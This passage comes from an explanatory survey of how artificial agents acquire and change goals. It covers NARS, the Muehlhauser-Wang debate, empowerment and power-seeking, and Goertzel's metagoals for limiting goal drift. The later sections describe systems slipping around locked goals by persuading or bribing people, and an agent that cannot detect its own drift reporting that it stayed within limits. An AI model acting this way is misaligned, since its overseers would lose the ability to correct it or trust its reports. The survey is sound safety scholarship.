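Xu's solution is a separate kind of motive, the anti-goal. An anti-goal's strength is the truth-value of "S implies the opposite of D". If pressing leads to hurt and hurt is an anti-goal, pressing becomes an anti-goal too. But the absence of hurt after pressing no longer counts in favour of pressing. To derive a goal of pressing, the system must find that hurt follows if it does not press and does not follow if it does. It can then conclude that pressing prevents hurt.

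Xu tested the idea in a minimal program on four cases, all with the light on.

| What happens | Motive | Derived motive | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing brings food | Get food | Goal of pressing | Presses |
| Pressing brings hurt | Avoid hurt | Anti-goal of pressing | Does not press |
| Hurt follows unless the system presses | Avoid hurt | Goal of pressing | Presses |
| Food follows unless the system presses | Get food | Anti-goal of pressing | Does not press |

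Each run lasted 160 cycles. For the first 80, the program acted at random to learn the effects of pressing, and then it followed the motives it had derived. A separate score, which the program did not use, rose by 1 for each piece of food and fell by 1 for each hurt. In the second half, the score kept rising in both food cases and stayed almost level in both hurt cases, as Xu had predicted. The test checks that the rules are coherent. It used only a few concepts, and Xu supplied the original motives.

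Xu also doubts that there is a good justification for the formulas that existing versions of NARS use to pass desire from goals to means. Some versions used f₁f₂ for the frequency but c₁c₂ for the confidence. For a means that works one time in five, with both confidences at 0.9, this gives a frequency of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.81, which is strong evidence against the means. With the standard formula, the confidence is only 0.16, so the same belief is only weak evidence. The choice of formula can therefore determine which goals a system adopts, and Wang's general theory does not specify which formula to use.

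Anti-goals differ from negative rewards. Xu points out that an agent that maximizes reward will choose an action with a negative expected reward if every alternative is worse. A NARS system acts only if an action has enough support of its own, and otherwise does nothing. The difference is smaller if the reward-maximizing agent can also do nothing, but NARS doesn't have to estimate the value of doing nothing.

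### Are derived goals only instrumental?

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AI safety, debated these questions with Wang in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (April 2012). He agrees that an advanced system's instrumental goals will change with experience, but he expects it to preserve its final goals, for much the same reason Omohundro gives. On this view, a robot that keeps boxing toys has just forgotten why it started.

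Wang's distinction between original and derived goals concerns where a goal came from, while Muehlhauser's distinction between final and instrumental goals concerns why the agent pursues it now, so a derived goal can be either final or instrumental. If the robot would stop boxing toys on learning that this no longer helped to clean the floor, the goal was instrumental. A NARS robot might not stop. The news would weaken its belief that connects toys with clean floors, and so weaken any further support from that source. But if the robot no longer has the goal of a clean floor, it may never reconsider the connection, and boxing toys may by then have support from other goals. In that case boxing toys functions as a final goal, even though it was derived.

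The argument for goal preservation also assumes an agent that judges every change by a final goal. In NARS, D summarizes only the goals that the system has at the moment, so it does not play that role, even though every desire-value measures how far something leads to D. Once boxing toys is one of those goals, D includes boxed toys, and new means can gain support by serving that goal. *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* concedes that one could describe the whole collection of goals as a single goal that changes over time, but says this is of little use for designing or understanding a system.

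NARS has fixed rules for deriving goals, pooling evidence and deleting goals, but these rules don't rank complete histories, so they are not a fixed standard of the kind AIXI has. NARS is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a system whose final goals change can't be specified precisely enough to build, though this doesn't settle whether it is better to build one.

### Is inconsistency a defect?

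Wang holds that a system's derived goals may contradict its original ones, except in very simple situations. In an online discussion of his paper, a reader asked whether he meant that such contradictions are unavoidable with practical methods or that they are desirable. Wang makes both claims, and they need different support.

Wang assumes that a system is short of knowledge, so it will derive some of its goals from wrong beliefs. Even two goals that are consistent in content compete for the system's limited time.

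To support the second claim, he points out that human nature grew out of animal nature and now departs from it, so a change of goals is not necessarily bad. But those who approve of this change are the ones whose goals changed. If evolution had a purpose, such as leaving as many descendants as possible, a person who gave up having children to compose music would have failed at it. A robot's owner is in the same position as evolution in this example. If the robot comes to prefer sorting toys to cleaning floors, it may be content with the change, but the owner no longer has a robot that cleans. The comparison with human nature shows that goal drift can lead to something valuable, but it gives an owner little reason to welcome it.

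### Education and control

Muehlhauser wanted AI safety research to speed up and AI capabilities research to slow down, so that people would know how to make a powerful system safe before they built one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who advocated what he called "friendly AI", hoped a system could keep the same known goals through many changes to its own program. Wang thinks this would require the system to foresee the consequences of its actions accurately, which no system with limited knowledge can do.

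Wang accepts that systems will probably derive dangerous goals, such as acquiring resources, as Omohundro predicted. But he argues that these systems will have other goals too, which a desire for resources need not override. People also have many motives that would be dangerous if they pursued them above all else. Wang considers it unrealistic to prevent such goals from forming in either people or machines, so he proposes keeping them from becoming dominant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would converge on similar instrumental ones. Wang replies that which goals become important depends on a system's experience.

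Wang gives experience as much weight as design because a system's derived goals come from its original goals and its beliefs, and its beliefs come from what has happened to it. Two systems with the same original goals may therefore end up with very different derived goals. In the dialogue he writes that a friendly AI will be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design". Parents can't arrange for a child to be born who will never commit a crime, but they can bring the child up well. Wang expects people to learn how to educate such systems mostly by working with early ones, and does not think anyone can prove a method of education correct in advance. He does not guarantee safety, since even a system with ideal goals could do harm through ignorance in an unfamiliar situation.

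Muehlhauser answered that the more knowledge and resources a system has, the more confidently we can predict that it will achieve its final goals. A superintelligent machine whose only aim was to finish a video game within half an hour would very probably do so. This argument is convincing for a machine with one fixed final goal, but Wang denies that an intelligent machine would have such a goal.

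Readers of the dialogue also debated the practical difficulty of educating an AI. One remarked that people are terrible at educating children, many of whom grow up to be awful, even though children have familiar drives and physical limits. Another replied that an AI's teachers, unlike parents, could monitor its thoughts, copy the versions that turned out well, and raise it in a controlled virtual world. A third noted that most people turn out no worse than average, which prompted the question of how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

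Wang's own theory implies that education has limits. He considers it practically impossible to control everything a system experiences, and a system that leaves its virtual classroom will go on deriving goals from its experiences outside. His argument is a good reason not to rely on a well-chosen original goal alone, but if he is right that neither design nor education can guarantee the result, it also strengthens the case for caution about building such systems. Wang nevertheless opposes slowing capabilities research. He argues that banning research because of imaginary risks does at least as much harm as risky research, and that nobody can work out how to make such a system safe without knowing how to build one. The first reader thought his comparison with raising children counted against spending more on safety research, but not against cutting funds for capabilities research.

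## Goals that arise from self-maintenance and exploration

A NARS system derives new goals, but only from goals that someone gave it at the start. Some researchers ask how an agent could acquire goals that nobody gave it. Some of them study living things, which must maintain themselves and so cannot treat all conditions alike. Others build programs that explore and set their own tasks.

### How an agent and its goals take shape

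Weinbaum and Veitas have three objections to Legg and Hutter's goal-based definition of intelligence. First, it assumes that agent and environment are already distinct, although an animal, for example, starts as a lump of identical cells and forms a boundary, senses and limbs only later. Second, it assumes that the agent already has a goal. A "universal goal" that covers every goal, as the universal prior covers every computable environment, could not fix this, because whatever an agent did for some goals would work against others. Third, the definition leaves out other agents whose goals are not yet settled. Two people who begin to work together may each find out what they want partly from how the other reacts, so at first neither has a definite goal for the other to discover.

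The last charge is too strong when applied to AIXI. A candidate program reads AIXI's actions, so it can simulate another agent that forms its goals in response to them, and AIXI can learn about this agent in the usual way. The only agents it cannot learn about this way are those that no program can simulate, such as a second AIXI. The other two charges describe AIXI correctly, since its boundary and its preference for a larger total reward exist before the first cycle.

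Weinbaum and Veitas call the process that forms agents and goals open-ended intelligence, and they describe it using two other terms, individuation and sense-making. Individuation, which they take from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, is the process by which something becomes a distinct individual. It starts with elements that do not fit together, such as two people who share no language, and continues as long as they keep adjusting to one another. Each adjustment limits which later adjustments are possible. Sense-making is individuation in cognition, where a world of separate things and relations gradually takes shape.

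They mention babies learning to talk, whose first utterances have no clear meaning. Suppose a baby babbles "mama" and its mother comes over when she hears it. The baby repeats this sound more often than others, the mother responds more reliably, and after some months both treat it as a call. The word, its meaning and the goal of calling her formed together, and the mother's habits changed too. The baby did not start with that goal and then look for a means, because at first it had no word and perhaps no clear idea of a separate person to call.

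A defender of AIXI could reply that the baby finds its mother's attention rewarding, so calling her is an instrumental goal. But this doesn't explain where the reward came from. The usual explanation is evolution, which Weinbaum and Veitas regard as the most important example of open-ended intelligence.

Weinbaum and Veitas explain values in the same way. Traders in a large market may at first ask very different prices for the same goods, but the prices converge as buyers and sellers exchange information, without anyone having chosen the final price. An agent's values likewise start out vague and conflicting, and some of them become stable. The enactive approach in cognitive science, on which Weinbaum and Veitas draw, also holds that organisms generate their own values, but it treats preserving the organism's identity as the basic value. Weinbaum and Veitas reject this. Something can replace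 a few of its parts at a time, keep most of its properties at each step and still end up radically different, so there may be no fixed identity to preserve.

### Values as many selectors

Heylighen also starts from living things but describes a more definite mechanism. A cell must constantly rebuild its own components from food and expel waste, or it dies. Some conditions are therefore good for it and others bad. Natural selection eliminates organisms that choose badly, but organisms have also evolved internal mechanisms that reject a harmful action before it can kill them. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these vicarious selectors.

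A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. The taste is an imperfect stand-in for natural selection, since some poisonous fruit is sweet. Later selectors correct or anticipate older ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, but an animal that can also imagine the pain will walk around the thorn bush.

Each selector responds to its own trigger, and Heylighen holds that nothing combines their outputs into a single utility. If an animal hears a twig crack as it approaches food, fear may take over and make it flee. People can also compare imagined futures and choose one as a goal, an ability Heylighen calls autotely, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". He compares the reflection before such a choice to a discussion among the selectors.

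One of his examples is that people eat without restraint when they are hungry and remember that they want to lose weight when they are not. This is compatible with a single utility function, which could give food a high value when a person is hungry and a low value when they are full. A change of mind about the same evening is stronger evidence against a single function. Someone may prefer in the afternoon to skip dessert that evening, prefer at the table to have it, and wish the next morning that they had skipped it. The two possible evenings, including how hungry the person is in each, are the same throughout, so no single function of the history can rank them both ways.

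### Emotions and the division of time

An agent with many possible pursuits must also decide how much time to give each one. In *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences*, Gros (2021) argues that no agent could decide this by calculating the best course for its whole life. The computation needed for forecasting, he says, grows too fast as an agent looks further ahead, and the other members of its society are trying to forecast too. He proposes that emotions solve the problem by providing criteria that apply to any activity. For instance, playing a violin piece badly and getting a speeding ticket can cause the same frustration.

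Gros illustrates the idea with a program that chooses between playing Go, playing chess and joining a chat. After each activity, the program evaluates the experience. A game might count as boring if the program's estimated chance of winning stayed above 70 percent, and as challenging if that chance fell very low at some point. Winning makes a game more satisfying. The designer gives the program a "character", a set of target shares for these experiences, and the program adjusts how often it chooses each activity to meet those targets.

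For example, suppose only Go and chat are available:

| | Satisfying | Challenging | Boring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Go | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Chat | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Half Go, half chat | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The program should divide its time equally between the two activities. If half of its recent experiences were boring, it is 30 percentage points above its target for boredom and can correct this by playing more Go. A program that earned a fixed average reward from each activity would instead spend all its time on whichever gave the higher reward.

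Gros intends the model only to show that emotions of this kind can be programmed, and does not claim that it matches particular brain processes. To test the theory on people, researchers could let them choose freely among several tasks and compare their choices with an earlier assessment of their character. Gros notes that nobody has yet worked out detailed procedures for such a test.

### Agents that choose their own tasks

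In machine learning, researchers have built agents that generate goals and practise them. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work. They define a goal as a pair: a compact description, such as target positions for some blocks, and a function that measures progress towards it. The agent repeats the following loop:

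1. It observes its situation and picks a goal.
2. It tries to reach the goal and stores what happens.
3. It reinterprets the attempt in the light of other goals. If it tried to put a block on a shelf but dropped it into a box, the attempt still shows how to put a block into a box.
4. It calculates rewards with the progress functions and uses them to improve its behaviour.
5. It updates its goal descriptions, its progress functions and its rule for picking goals.

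Most of the agents in the survey do only part of the last step, because their designers supply the possible goals and the progress functions. Agents that learn their goals from experience can usually pick only goals similar to situations they have already met. The agent IMAGINE, however, describes new goals by recombining language from earlier ones.

A common rule for picking goals uses learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate. Suppose a robot has these records:

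| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| Stack three blocks | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Predict a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Lift a table bolted to the floor | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The robot will mostly practise stacking three blocks until it stops improving. If it favoured goals of medium difficulty instead, it would waste time on the coin. Many agents choose goals by how much their performance is changing, in either direction, so they also return to skills they are losing.

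Agents built on language models can invent goals in ordinary words. According to *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent's implementation or system prompt always constrains these goals, even if the prompt only tells the agent to maximize its long-term creative impact.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave their agents no task and no score for choosing one. They placed thirteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. Each agent had a body, a written memory and a file that described it as curious and easily bored. The agents built towers, drew pictures with blocks, invented versions of basketball and bowling, and experimented with the island's physics. One agent checked its record of 50 juggling catches and found the catches were too quick to be genuine. It cancelled the record and tried again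 under stricter rules.

The researchers then gave these agents and thirteen newcomers the same one-hour tasks. One task was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island starts with only enough blocks for two such towers, but throwing a rock hard enough creates more. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the newcomers. After the researchers deleted the rock trick from one agent's memory, its count fell from six towers to two. Experience could also do harm, as with another agent that had wrongly concluded that placing blocks was unreliable and built taller towers once the researchers deleted this belief.

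Heylighen argues that language models can form goals only in the service of a user's goal. The island agents are evidence against this, because no user asked for basketball or juggling. He could answer that the agents' preferences came from the human texts they learned from and the file that described them as curious. This would explain where the goals came from, but the agents still chose them without a user's goal to serve.

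### Empowerment

Another way to do without a given goal is to have the agent seek control over its surroundings. Empowerment measures this control as the most information that an agent's actions can carry about its later state. For an agent in state s that takes n actions,

empowerment(s) = max I(a₁…aₙ ; sₙ), over all probability distributions for the n actions.

Here sₙ is the state after the n actions, and I is mutual information, the number of bits of information the actions provide about that state. *Empowerment* (2013) defines the later state as what the agent's sensors register, so effects the agent cannot perceive do not count. If every action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

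For example, suppose a robot on a grid can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is, and a wall blocks any move into it.

| Robot's position | Reachable in one step | Reachable in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of a large room | 5 squares, 2.32 bits | 13 squares, 3.70 bits |
| Corner of the room | 3 squares, 1.58 bits | 6 squares, 2.58 bits |
| Locked closet one square in size | 1 square, 0 bits | 1 square, 0 bits |

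The maximum in the formula matters if many actions do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent chose each action with equal probability, its actions would carry 0.08 bits of information, because the result would almost always be the same. But the agent can reach either state at will, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

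The agent uses this distribution of actions only to measure control, not to choose what to do. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes a simple version in which the agent calculates the empowerment of every state it can reach in one step and moves to the state with the highest value. The robot would therefore leave the corner to gain more options. In the middle of the room, all the nearby squares have the same value, so the robot would have no reason to use any particular option and would wander at random.

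Ringstrom, in *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, nevertheless argues that a hierarchical form of empowerment could generate goals for an agent throughout its life. Colas and colleagues point out a connection with agents that practise their own goals. The mutual information between goals Z and the states S that the agent reaches is

I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S),

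where H(Z) measures how varied the goals are and H(Z | S) how uncertain the goal remains once the result is known. If a robot aims for each of a room's four corners equally often and always succeeds, the first term is 2 bits and the second is 0, for a total of 2 bits. If it ends up in the same corner whatever its goal, the total is 0. An agent can therefore increase its control by taking on more varied goals and by reaching them more reliably.

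### Does AIXI seek empowerment?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an agent like AIXI would seek control even apart from the reward it brings. They begin with Self-AIXI, a variant that Hutter and several colleagues introduced in 2023. Instead of searching through all possible plans, Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions with a weighted mixture of policies, written ζ. In Hayashi and Takahashi's version, the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

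Q(a) − λ ln(π*(a)/ζ(a)),

where Q(a) is the total reward it expects after a, π* is the optimal policy, and λ determines how much the second term counts. The average of the logarithm over the optimal policy's actions is the divergence between π* and ζ, a measure of how much the two policies differ. Hayashi and Takahashi then derive a relation that amounts to

variational empowerment = mutual information between actions and results − divergence between π* and ζ.

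Variational empowerment is a lower bound on the mutual information. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximizes empowerment, which would make power-seeking an end in itself as well as a means to reward.

This conclusion doesn't follow. When the divergence reaches zero, the estimate equals the mutual information, but the mutual information may still be low. Suppose the only reward on the grid is in a corner. A robot that follows the optimal policy exactly goes there and stays, although it would have more control in the middle of the room, where its one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits instead of 1.58.

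Hayashi and Takahashi also added the logarithmic term themselves, as their appendix shows, and setting λ to 0 gives the original Self-AIXI. They illustrate their argument with two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one of which leaves the agent more options. They write that an agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent between the two, while one that seeks empowerment would prefer the region with more options. But AIXI also counts later rewards, so it would prefer that region too whenever it expected the extra options to lead to more reward, which is the familiar instrumental reason for seeking power.

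### Another fixed standard?

An agent may pursue novelty or control endlessly and still score every history by the same rule. For its goals to change, it must be able to reverse its preference between two complete histories, as in the dessert example.

| Proposal | What stays fixed | Can the preference reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | The measure of control | No |
| Gros's emotions | The character | No |
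| Goals picked by learning progress | The rule for picking goals | Yes, when the agent picks a new goal |
| Heylighen's selectors | The inherited selectors | Yes, when a different selector takes over |
| Open-ended intelligence | Nothing specified in advance | Yes |

Empowerment and Gros's character are therefore fixed standards, like the scores used by knowledge-seeking agents and the interactivity measure of Lewandowski and colleagues. Novelty search also scores every result by a fixed rule.

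Agents that pick their own goals are harder to classify. A robot that is trying to build a tower prefers a future in which the tower stands. An hour later it may be practising knocking towers down and prefer a future in which the tower falls. Learning progress determines which goal the robot picks next, but nothing in this process makes it abandon an attempt that would ruin its ability to learn. The rule for picking goals is therefore fixed, but it is not the final goal behind everything the robot does. If the agent also learns its own progress functions, what counts as success at a given task can change too.

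On Heylighen's account, organisms do not aim at survival in everything they do, so survival does not give them a fixed standard. An animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, even if the berry is harmless. Survival explains why the animal has this reaction but need not be its goal. Also, if Weinbaum and Veitas are right that an organism's identity can drift, a rule that rewards its survival must specify how much it can change and still count as the same organism.

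A fixed standard makes a proposal easier to test. We can calculate in advance that an empowerment-seeking robot should leave the corner, so a robot that stays there counts against the design. An observer can also check whether Gros's program is bored as often as its character prescribes. Heylighen's account is testable for single selectors, such as the reaction to bitterness, but as a general theory it predicts behaviour only if it specifies which selector determines the action when several respond at once. Otherwise it is consistent with an animal either fleeing or continuing to eat when a twig cracks.

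Weinbaum and Veitas's proposal is the hardest to test. They treat every individual as the solution to a problem that we can infer only afterwards, from the individual. This makes it unclear what would count as a failure, because even a baby that never learned to call its mother would presumably have solved some other problem.

They sketch a measure of open-ended intelligence for a group of interacting parts. It is based on integration, or how strongly the parts' states depend on one another, and operational complexity, or how many different behaviours the whole group can show. They do not specify how to combine the two, and their formula for complexity conflicts with their description. They write that a group of completely independent parts has the highest complexity, but the formula averages the mutual information between subgroups, which is zero if the parts are independent.

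Weinbaum and Veitas call these formulas preliminary. In their 2015 paper, they had no working simulation and were unsure whether anyone could measure individuation in general. They also acknowledge that the results of such a process seem inherently unpredictable, which makes the process hard to put to use, and they suggest looking for ways to guide it or combine it with goal-directed designs. Goertzel has since proposed a formal version of open-ended intelligence.

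## Metagoals that limit how fast goals change

A system that forms its own goals might also drop them suddenly, including those its makers were relying on. Goertzel shares Weinbaum and Veitas's view that advanced systems will be open-ended, and he expects them to rewrite their software, their hardware and eventually their top-level goals. He wants to leave them this freedom while making abrupt goal changes unlikely. He considers two properties such a system might have. A system with goal stability keeps its top-level goals nearly the same however much else it rewrites, while one with moderated goal evolution may keep changing them indefinitely, but only at a moderate pace.

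One safeguard is to lock some goals. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes agents with five layers of goals, from an unchangeable safety constitution at the top to the current task at the bottom. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but never override it. An agent may adopt a new subgoal on its own only if the change is reversible, has a limited budget of time or money, and adds no permissions. Goertzel thinks locks will fail for systems at or above human level, because their adaptable parts will often find ways around the rigid ones. A system that deals with people can also ask, bribe or persuade them to change the locked parts. Adding a second AI as a guard doesn't help unless the guard has suitable motives.

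Goertzel would instead make the limit one of the system's own goals. A metagoal is a goal about how the system's other goals may change. The system spends most of its effort on its ordinary goals, which he calls base goals, and some on the metagoal.

### Three versions of the metagoal

The metagoal for goal stability requires each change of goals to be smaller than the one before:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c less than 1.

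G(t) is the set of goals at time t, N is the interval between comparisons, and d measures how much two sets of goals differ. Suppose c is 0.5, and a cleaning robot shifts 10 percent of its effort from floors to windows in January. It must then shift less than 5 percent in February and less than 2.5 percent in March.

In the first version, the system may rewrite its base goals but not the metagoal or the measure d. In the second, it may also rewrite the metagoal, provided that these changes shrink too. In the third, it may rewrite even the measure, because a more intelligent system should be a better judge of whether two goals are alike. It uses its current measure to decide how much the new one differs. Goertzel doesn't consider this circularity a problem, since the measure can be a program that compares programs, including other versions of itself.

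Existing systems already edit the process they use to edit themselves. The coding agent in *Darwin Godel Machine* had a fixed method for generating improvements, and *Hyperagents* (2026) extends that agent by making the method editable too. But the extended system aims to get better at given tasks, and it does not test whether a metagoal can control how fast goals change.

### The contraction mapping theorem

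Suppose that each month the robot changes the share of its effort that goes to windows to half the old share plus 0.3. A robot that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.4, 0.5 and then 0.55, while one that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, 0.7 and then 0.65. Both approach 0.6, the only share that the rule leaves unchanged. Each update halves the difference between any two robots' shares.

The contraction mapping theorem generalizes this. Let F be an updating rule on a space without gaps, and suppose that for some c less than 1,

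d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y), for every x and y.

Then F has exactly one fixed point, a state that updating does not change, and repeated updating approaches it from any starting state. Goertzel wants to show that a system with his metagoal behaves like such a rule, so that its goals converge.

The metagoal is a weaker requirement than the theorem's because it compares successive changes in one system, while the theorem's compares any two starting points. For example, a robot that raises its share for windows by 0.1, then by 0.05, then by 0.025 and so on satisfies the metagoal if c is 0.6. Its share approaches 0.4 if it started at 0.2, and 0.7 if it started at 0.5, so two such robots stay 0.3 apart forever. The metagoal makes each robot's goals settle but doesn't determine where they settle. The limit on their total change depends on c. After a first change of 10 percentage points, the total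 stays below 20 points if c is 0.5, but the limit is 200 points if c is 0.95, which is no limit on a scale of 100.

If random events also push the robot's share up or down by as much as 0.1 at each update, the halving rule keeps the share between 0.4 and 0.8 in the long run, but it never settles. The robot then breaks the metagoal, taken literally, whenever a small change precedes a larger one. Goertzel compares such a system to a damped spring that keeps receiving random kicks. He therefore describes it by a probability distribution over its possible states, and looks for a distribution that stays the same from one long interval to the next.

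But goals can be very unstable even when their distribution is stable. A robot that chooses at random each morning between floors, windows and laundry has the same probabilities every day, whatever it did before, so it meets the theorem's condition on distributions. Yet its goal changes on two days out of three. The theorem therefore doesn't establish goal stability even where it applies, and the system still has to succeed at keeping its individual changes small.

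Goertzel calls his treatment semi-formal and only sketches the proofs. He argues that the system will contract "on average" because it keeps working to steady its goals, then lists seven ways this could fail, including the following. The system may put too little effort into the metagoal, or its surroundings may disturb its goals faster than it can steady them. Rare disasters may outweigh many small corrections. The measure of goal change may also miss what matters. If it counted changed words, it would show little difference between "clean while the baby is awake" and "clean while the baby is asleep". Finally, the system may rewrite itself in ways the metagoal doesn't cover, gradually weakening the metagoal's influence. This last problem is close to his own objection to locked goals, since a system clever enough to get around a lock might get around a metagoal too. He replies that he is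 trying to make good behaviour more likely, not to guarantee it.

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) counts metagoals among the conceptual foundations of the subject. It studies whether a system that has modified itself can still generalize from what it learns, a question those foundations leave open.

### Limiting the pace without stopping change

For moderated goal evolution, Goertzel sets a target for how much the goals may vary in a given period, instead of aiming for ever smaller changes. The system estimates the largest variation that could plausibly have occurred and brings this figure closer to the target at each step. Read literally, the rule also means that a system whose goals vary less than the target should change them more.

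Limiting how fast goals change does not limit how far they can eventually move. If the robot may shift 5 percent of its effort each month, it can go from caring only about floors to caring only about windows in 20 months. To prevent this, a designer could also limit the total distance from the original goals. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for monitoring self-improving systems, requires an index of goal drift to stay below a threshold through every cycle of improvement. If such an index measures distance from the original goals, the threshold stops slow drift, but it also stops the continued growth that Goertzel wants to allow.

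He calls the contraction approach a "blunt instrument" because it forces a system to make progress towards its target at every step. His alternative uses Schauder's theorem, which has weaker requirements and a weaker conclusion. The updating rule must be continuous, meaning that small differences in a state lead to small differences in the next one. The set of possible states must be compact, which roughly means that a finite number of them come close to all the others, and convex, which means that any weighted average of two possible states is also possible. Under these conditions a fixed point exists, but updating may not lead to it. Suppose a robot divides its effort between windows and floors, and each month gives windows the share that floors got the month before. An even split would stay the same, but a robot that starts with a share of 0.2 for windows would alternate between 0.2 and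 0.8 forever.

The robot has to search for the fixed point. It can work out that a share of 0 would rise and a share of 1 would fall, conclude that the fixed point lies in between, and try the middle. This is easy with a single number. With 20 settings and ten values for each, there are 10^20 combinations, and testing one may require a detailed simulation of a different version of the system. Machine learning could help by predicting which combinations are worth testing. Even so, Goertzel reserves this method for what he calls rich-resources minds, which can run large numbers of such simulations. He says that humans, and probably the first human-level machines, can't run that many.

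The corresponding metagoal requires the system to change its goals by no more than an amount k in each interval, keep its future states within a region where Schauder's conditions probably hold, and search for modifications that satisfy both its goals and the metagoal. Goertzel considers the conditions realistic for a time because hardware limits the states a system can reach. But he assumes that the search will bring the system close to a fixed point, and the robot with random goals is also a fixed point, ruled out only by the limit k. If the system may also rewrite its measure of change, k is a less reliable limit, because a new measure that halved every difference would let goals change twice as fast.

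Goertzel expects that, as a useful side effect, a system that has to predict what its own variants would do will have a reason to stay simple enough to understand. But a system can be far from understanding itself. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel reports that an experimental agent called Max Botnick audited seven of its beliefs about itself and missed all five inflated ones, which a colleague's questions later revealed. He then added to his theory of honest agents the result that no penalty, however large, will make an agent avoid its hidden errors if its checks reveal none of them. The same would apply to a metagoal, because a system that can't detect a change in its goals will report that it has kept within the limit.

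### MetaMo

In August 2025 Lian and Goertzel published MetaMo, a design for the motivational system of an artificial mind. It treats the system's goals and modulators as a single state. Modulators are settings, such as arousal or focus, that affect how the system thinks rather than what it pursues. In each cycle the system appraises what the situation means for this state, then decides what to do. Two "overgoals" influence the whole process: individuation, which favours continuity and safety, and transcendence, which favours exploration and change.

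MetaMo states its contraction condition for any two states, as the theorem does, but adds an allowance for error:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε.

If c is 0.5 and ε is 0.05, two copies of a system that start far apart would end up at most about 0.1 apart, though they might not reach the same state or stop changing. If c is 0.9 instead, the gap could be as large as 0.5.

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) adapts the design to agents whose main activity is talking. Earlier systems of this family regulated bodily needs, while these agents regulate needs such as competence, reducing uncertainty, closeness to the user and staying within legitimate bounds. They try to keep each need within an acceptable range rather than maximize any of them. When a distressed student opens a conversation with a meditation guide, the needs to care and to be competent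 become urgent, and the agent responds with empathy followed by a breathing exercise. It may also choose to stay silent. A research assistant with the same machinery but different weights asks a clarifying question before it searches the literature, because asking reduces its uncertainty with less effort.

At the end of each cycle, the agent moves only part of the way from its present state x towards the new state x* that it has worked out:

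next state = (1 − α) × x + α × x*.

Individuation lowers α and transcendence raises it. If a goal has a weight of 0.2 and its target weight is 0.6, the agent moves the weight to 0.24 when α is 0.1 and to 0.4 when α is 0.5.

This keeps each step small but doesn't produce contraction by itself. Suppose the target weight x* is always the nearer end of the scale, 0 or 1, and α is 0.1. Weights of 0.49 and 0.51 then become 0.441 and 0.559, and keep moving apart until one is almost 0 and the other almost 1. Whether MetaMo contracts therefore depends on how the agent works out x*. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not completed the mathematical link between their rule for scoring actions and the contraction guarantee, and that they have not fully implemented the system. Their worked examples concern which need comes first at a given moment, and neither agent revises a top-level goal.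 MetaMo's code is public, according to the project notice *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, so other researchers could test whether the condition holds.

### Goals that grow back

All these metagoals assume that the system has a goal in the first place, and a sentence in its memory may not be enough for that. In *Goals That Grow Back* (July 2026), Goertzel separates three grades of having a goal:

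- A goal is stored if some part of the system states it, such as a line in a prompt.
- It is stable if the system's deliberate changes to itself do not lead away from it.
- It is possessed if the system would regenerate it after losing the statement, and the restored goal would again control what the system does.

An honest person illustrates the third grade. If they lost the explicit intention to be honest, they would still notice deceptions, find evasion an effort and remember how past lies had hurt them. Goertzel expects these habits and memories to restore the intention. He believes his OmegaClaw agents, which combine a language model with a lasting symbolic memory, can possess goals in this sense.

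Two experiments by other researchers show why the grades need separate tests. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 runs in which six language models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model and persisted through more than 100 modifications. But these were stated values, and the study did not measure whether the models acted on them. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), restoring an agent's original description of itself did not restore its original behaviour, because its memory still reflected the intervening period. The experiment used one family of models and a small set of tasks. It suggests that a stored goal can be restored without guiding behaviour again, and that a system may keep a goal it has picked up along the way.

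Goertzel measures possession of a goal with a number. It is zero when the goal is fully connected to the system's memories and actions, and it rises as connections disappear. It corresponds to the expected time to recovery. A system possesses the goal if its ordinary operation lowers the number and damage raises it only in proportion to the severity of the damage. In his planned implementation, repair rules help lower the number. One rule derives the statement of a goal again if it is missing but the memories behind it survive. Another reconnects the statement if it no longer affects decisions.

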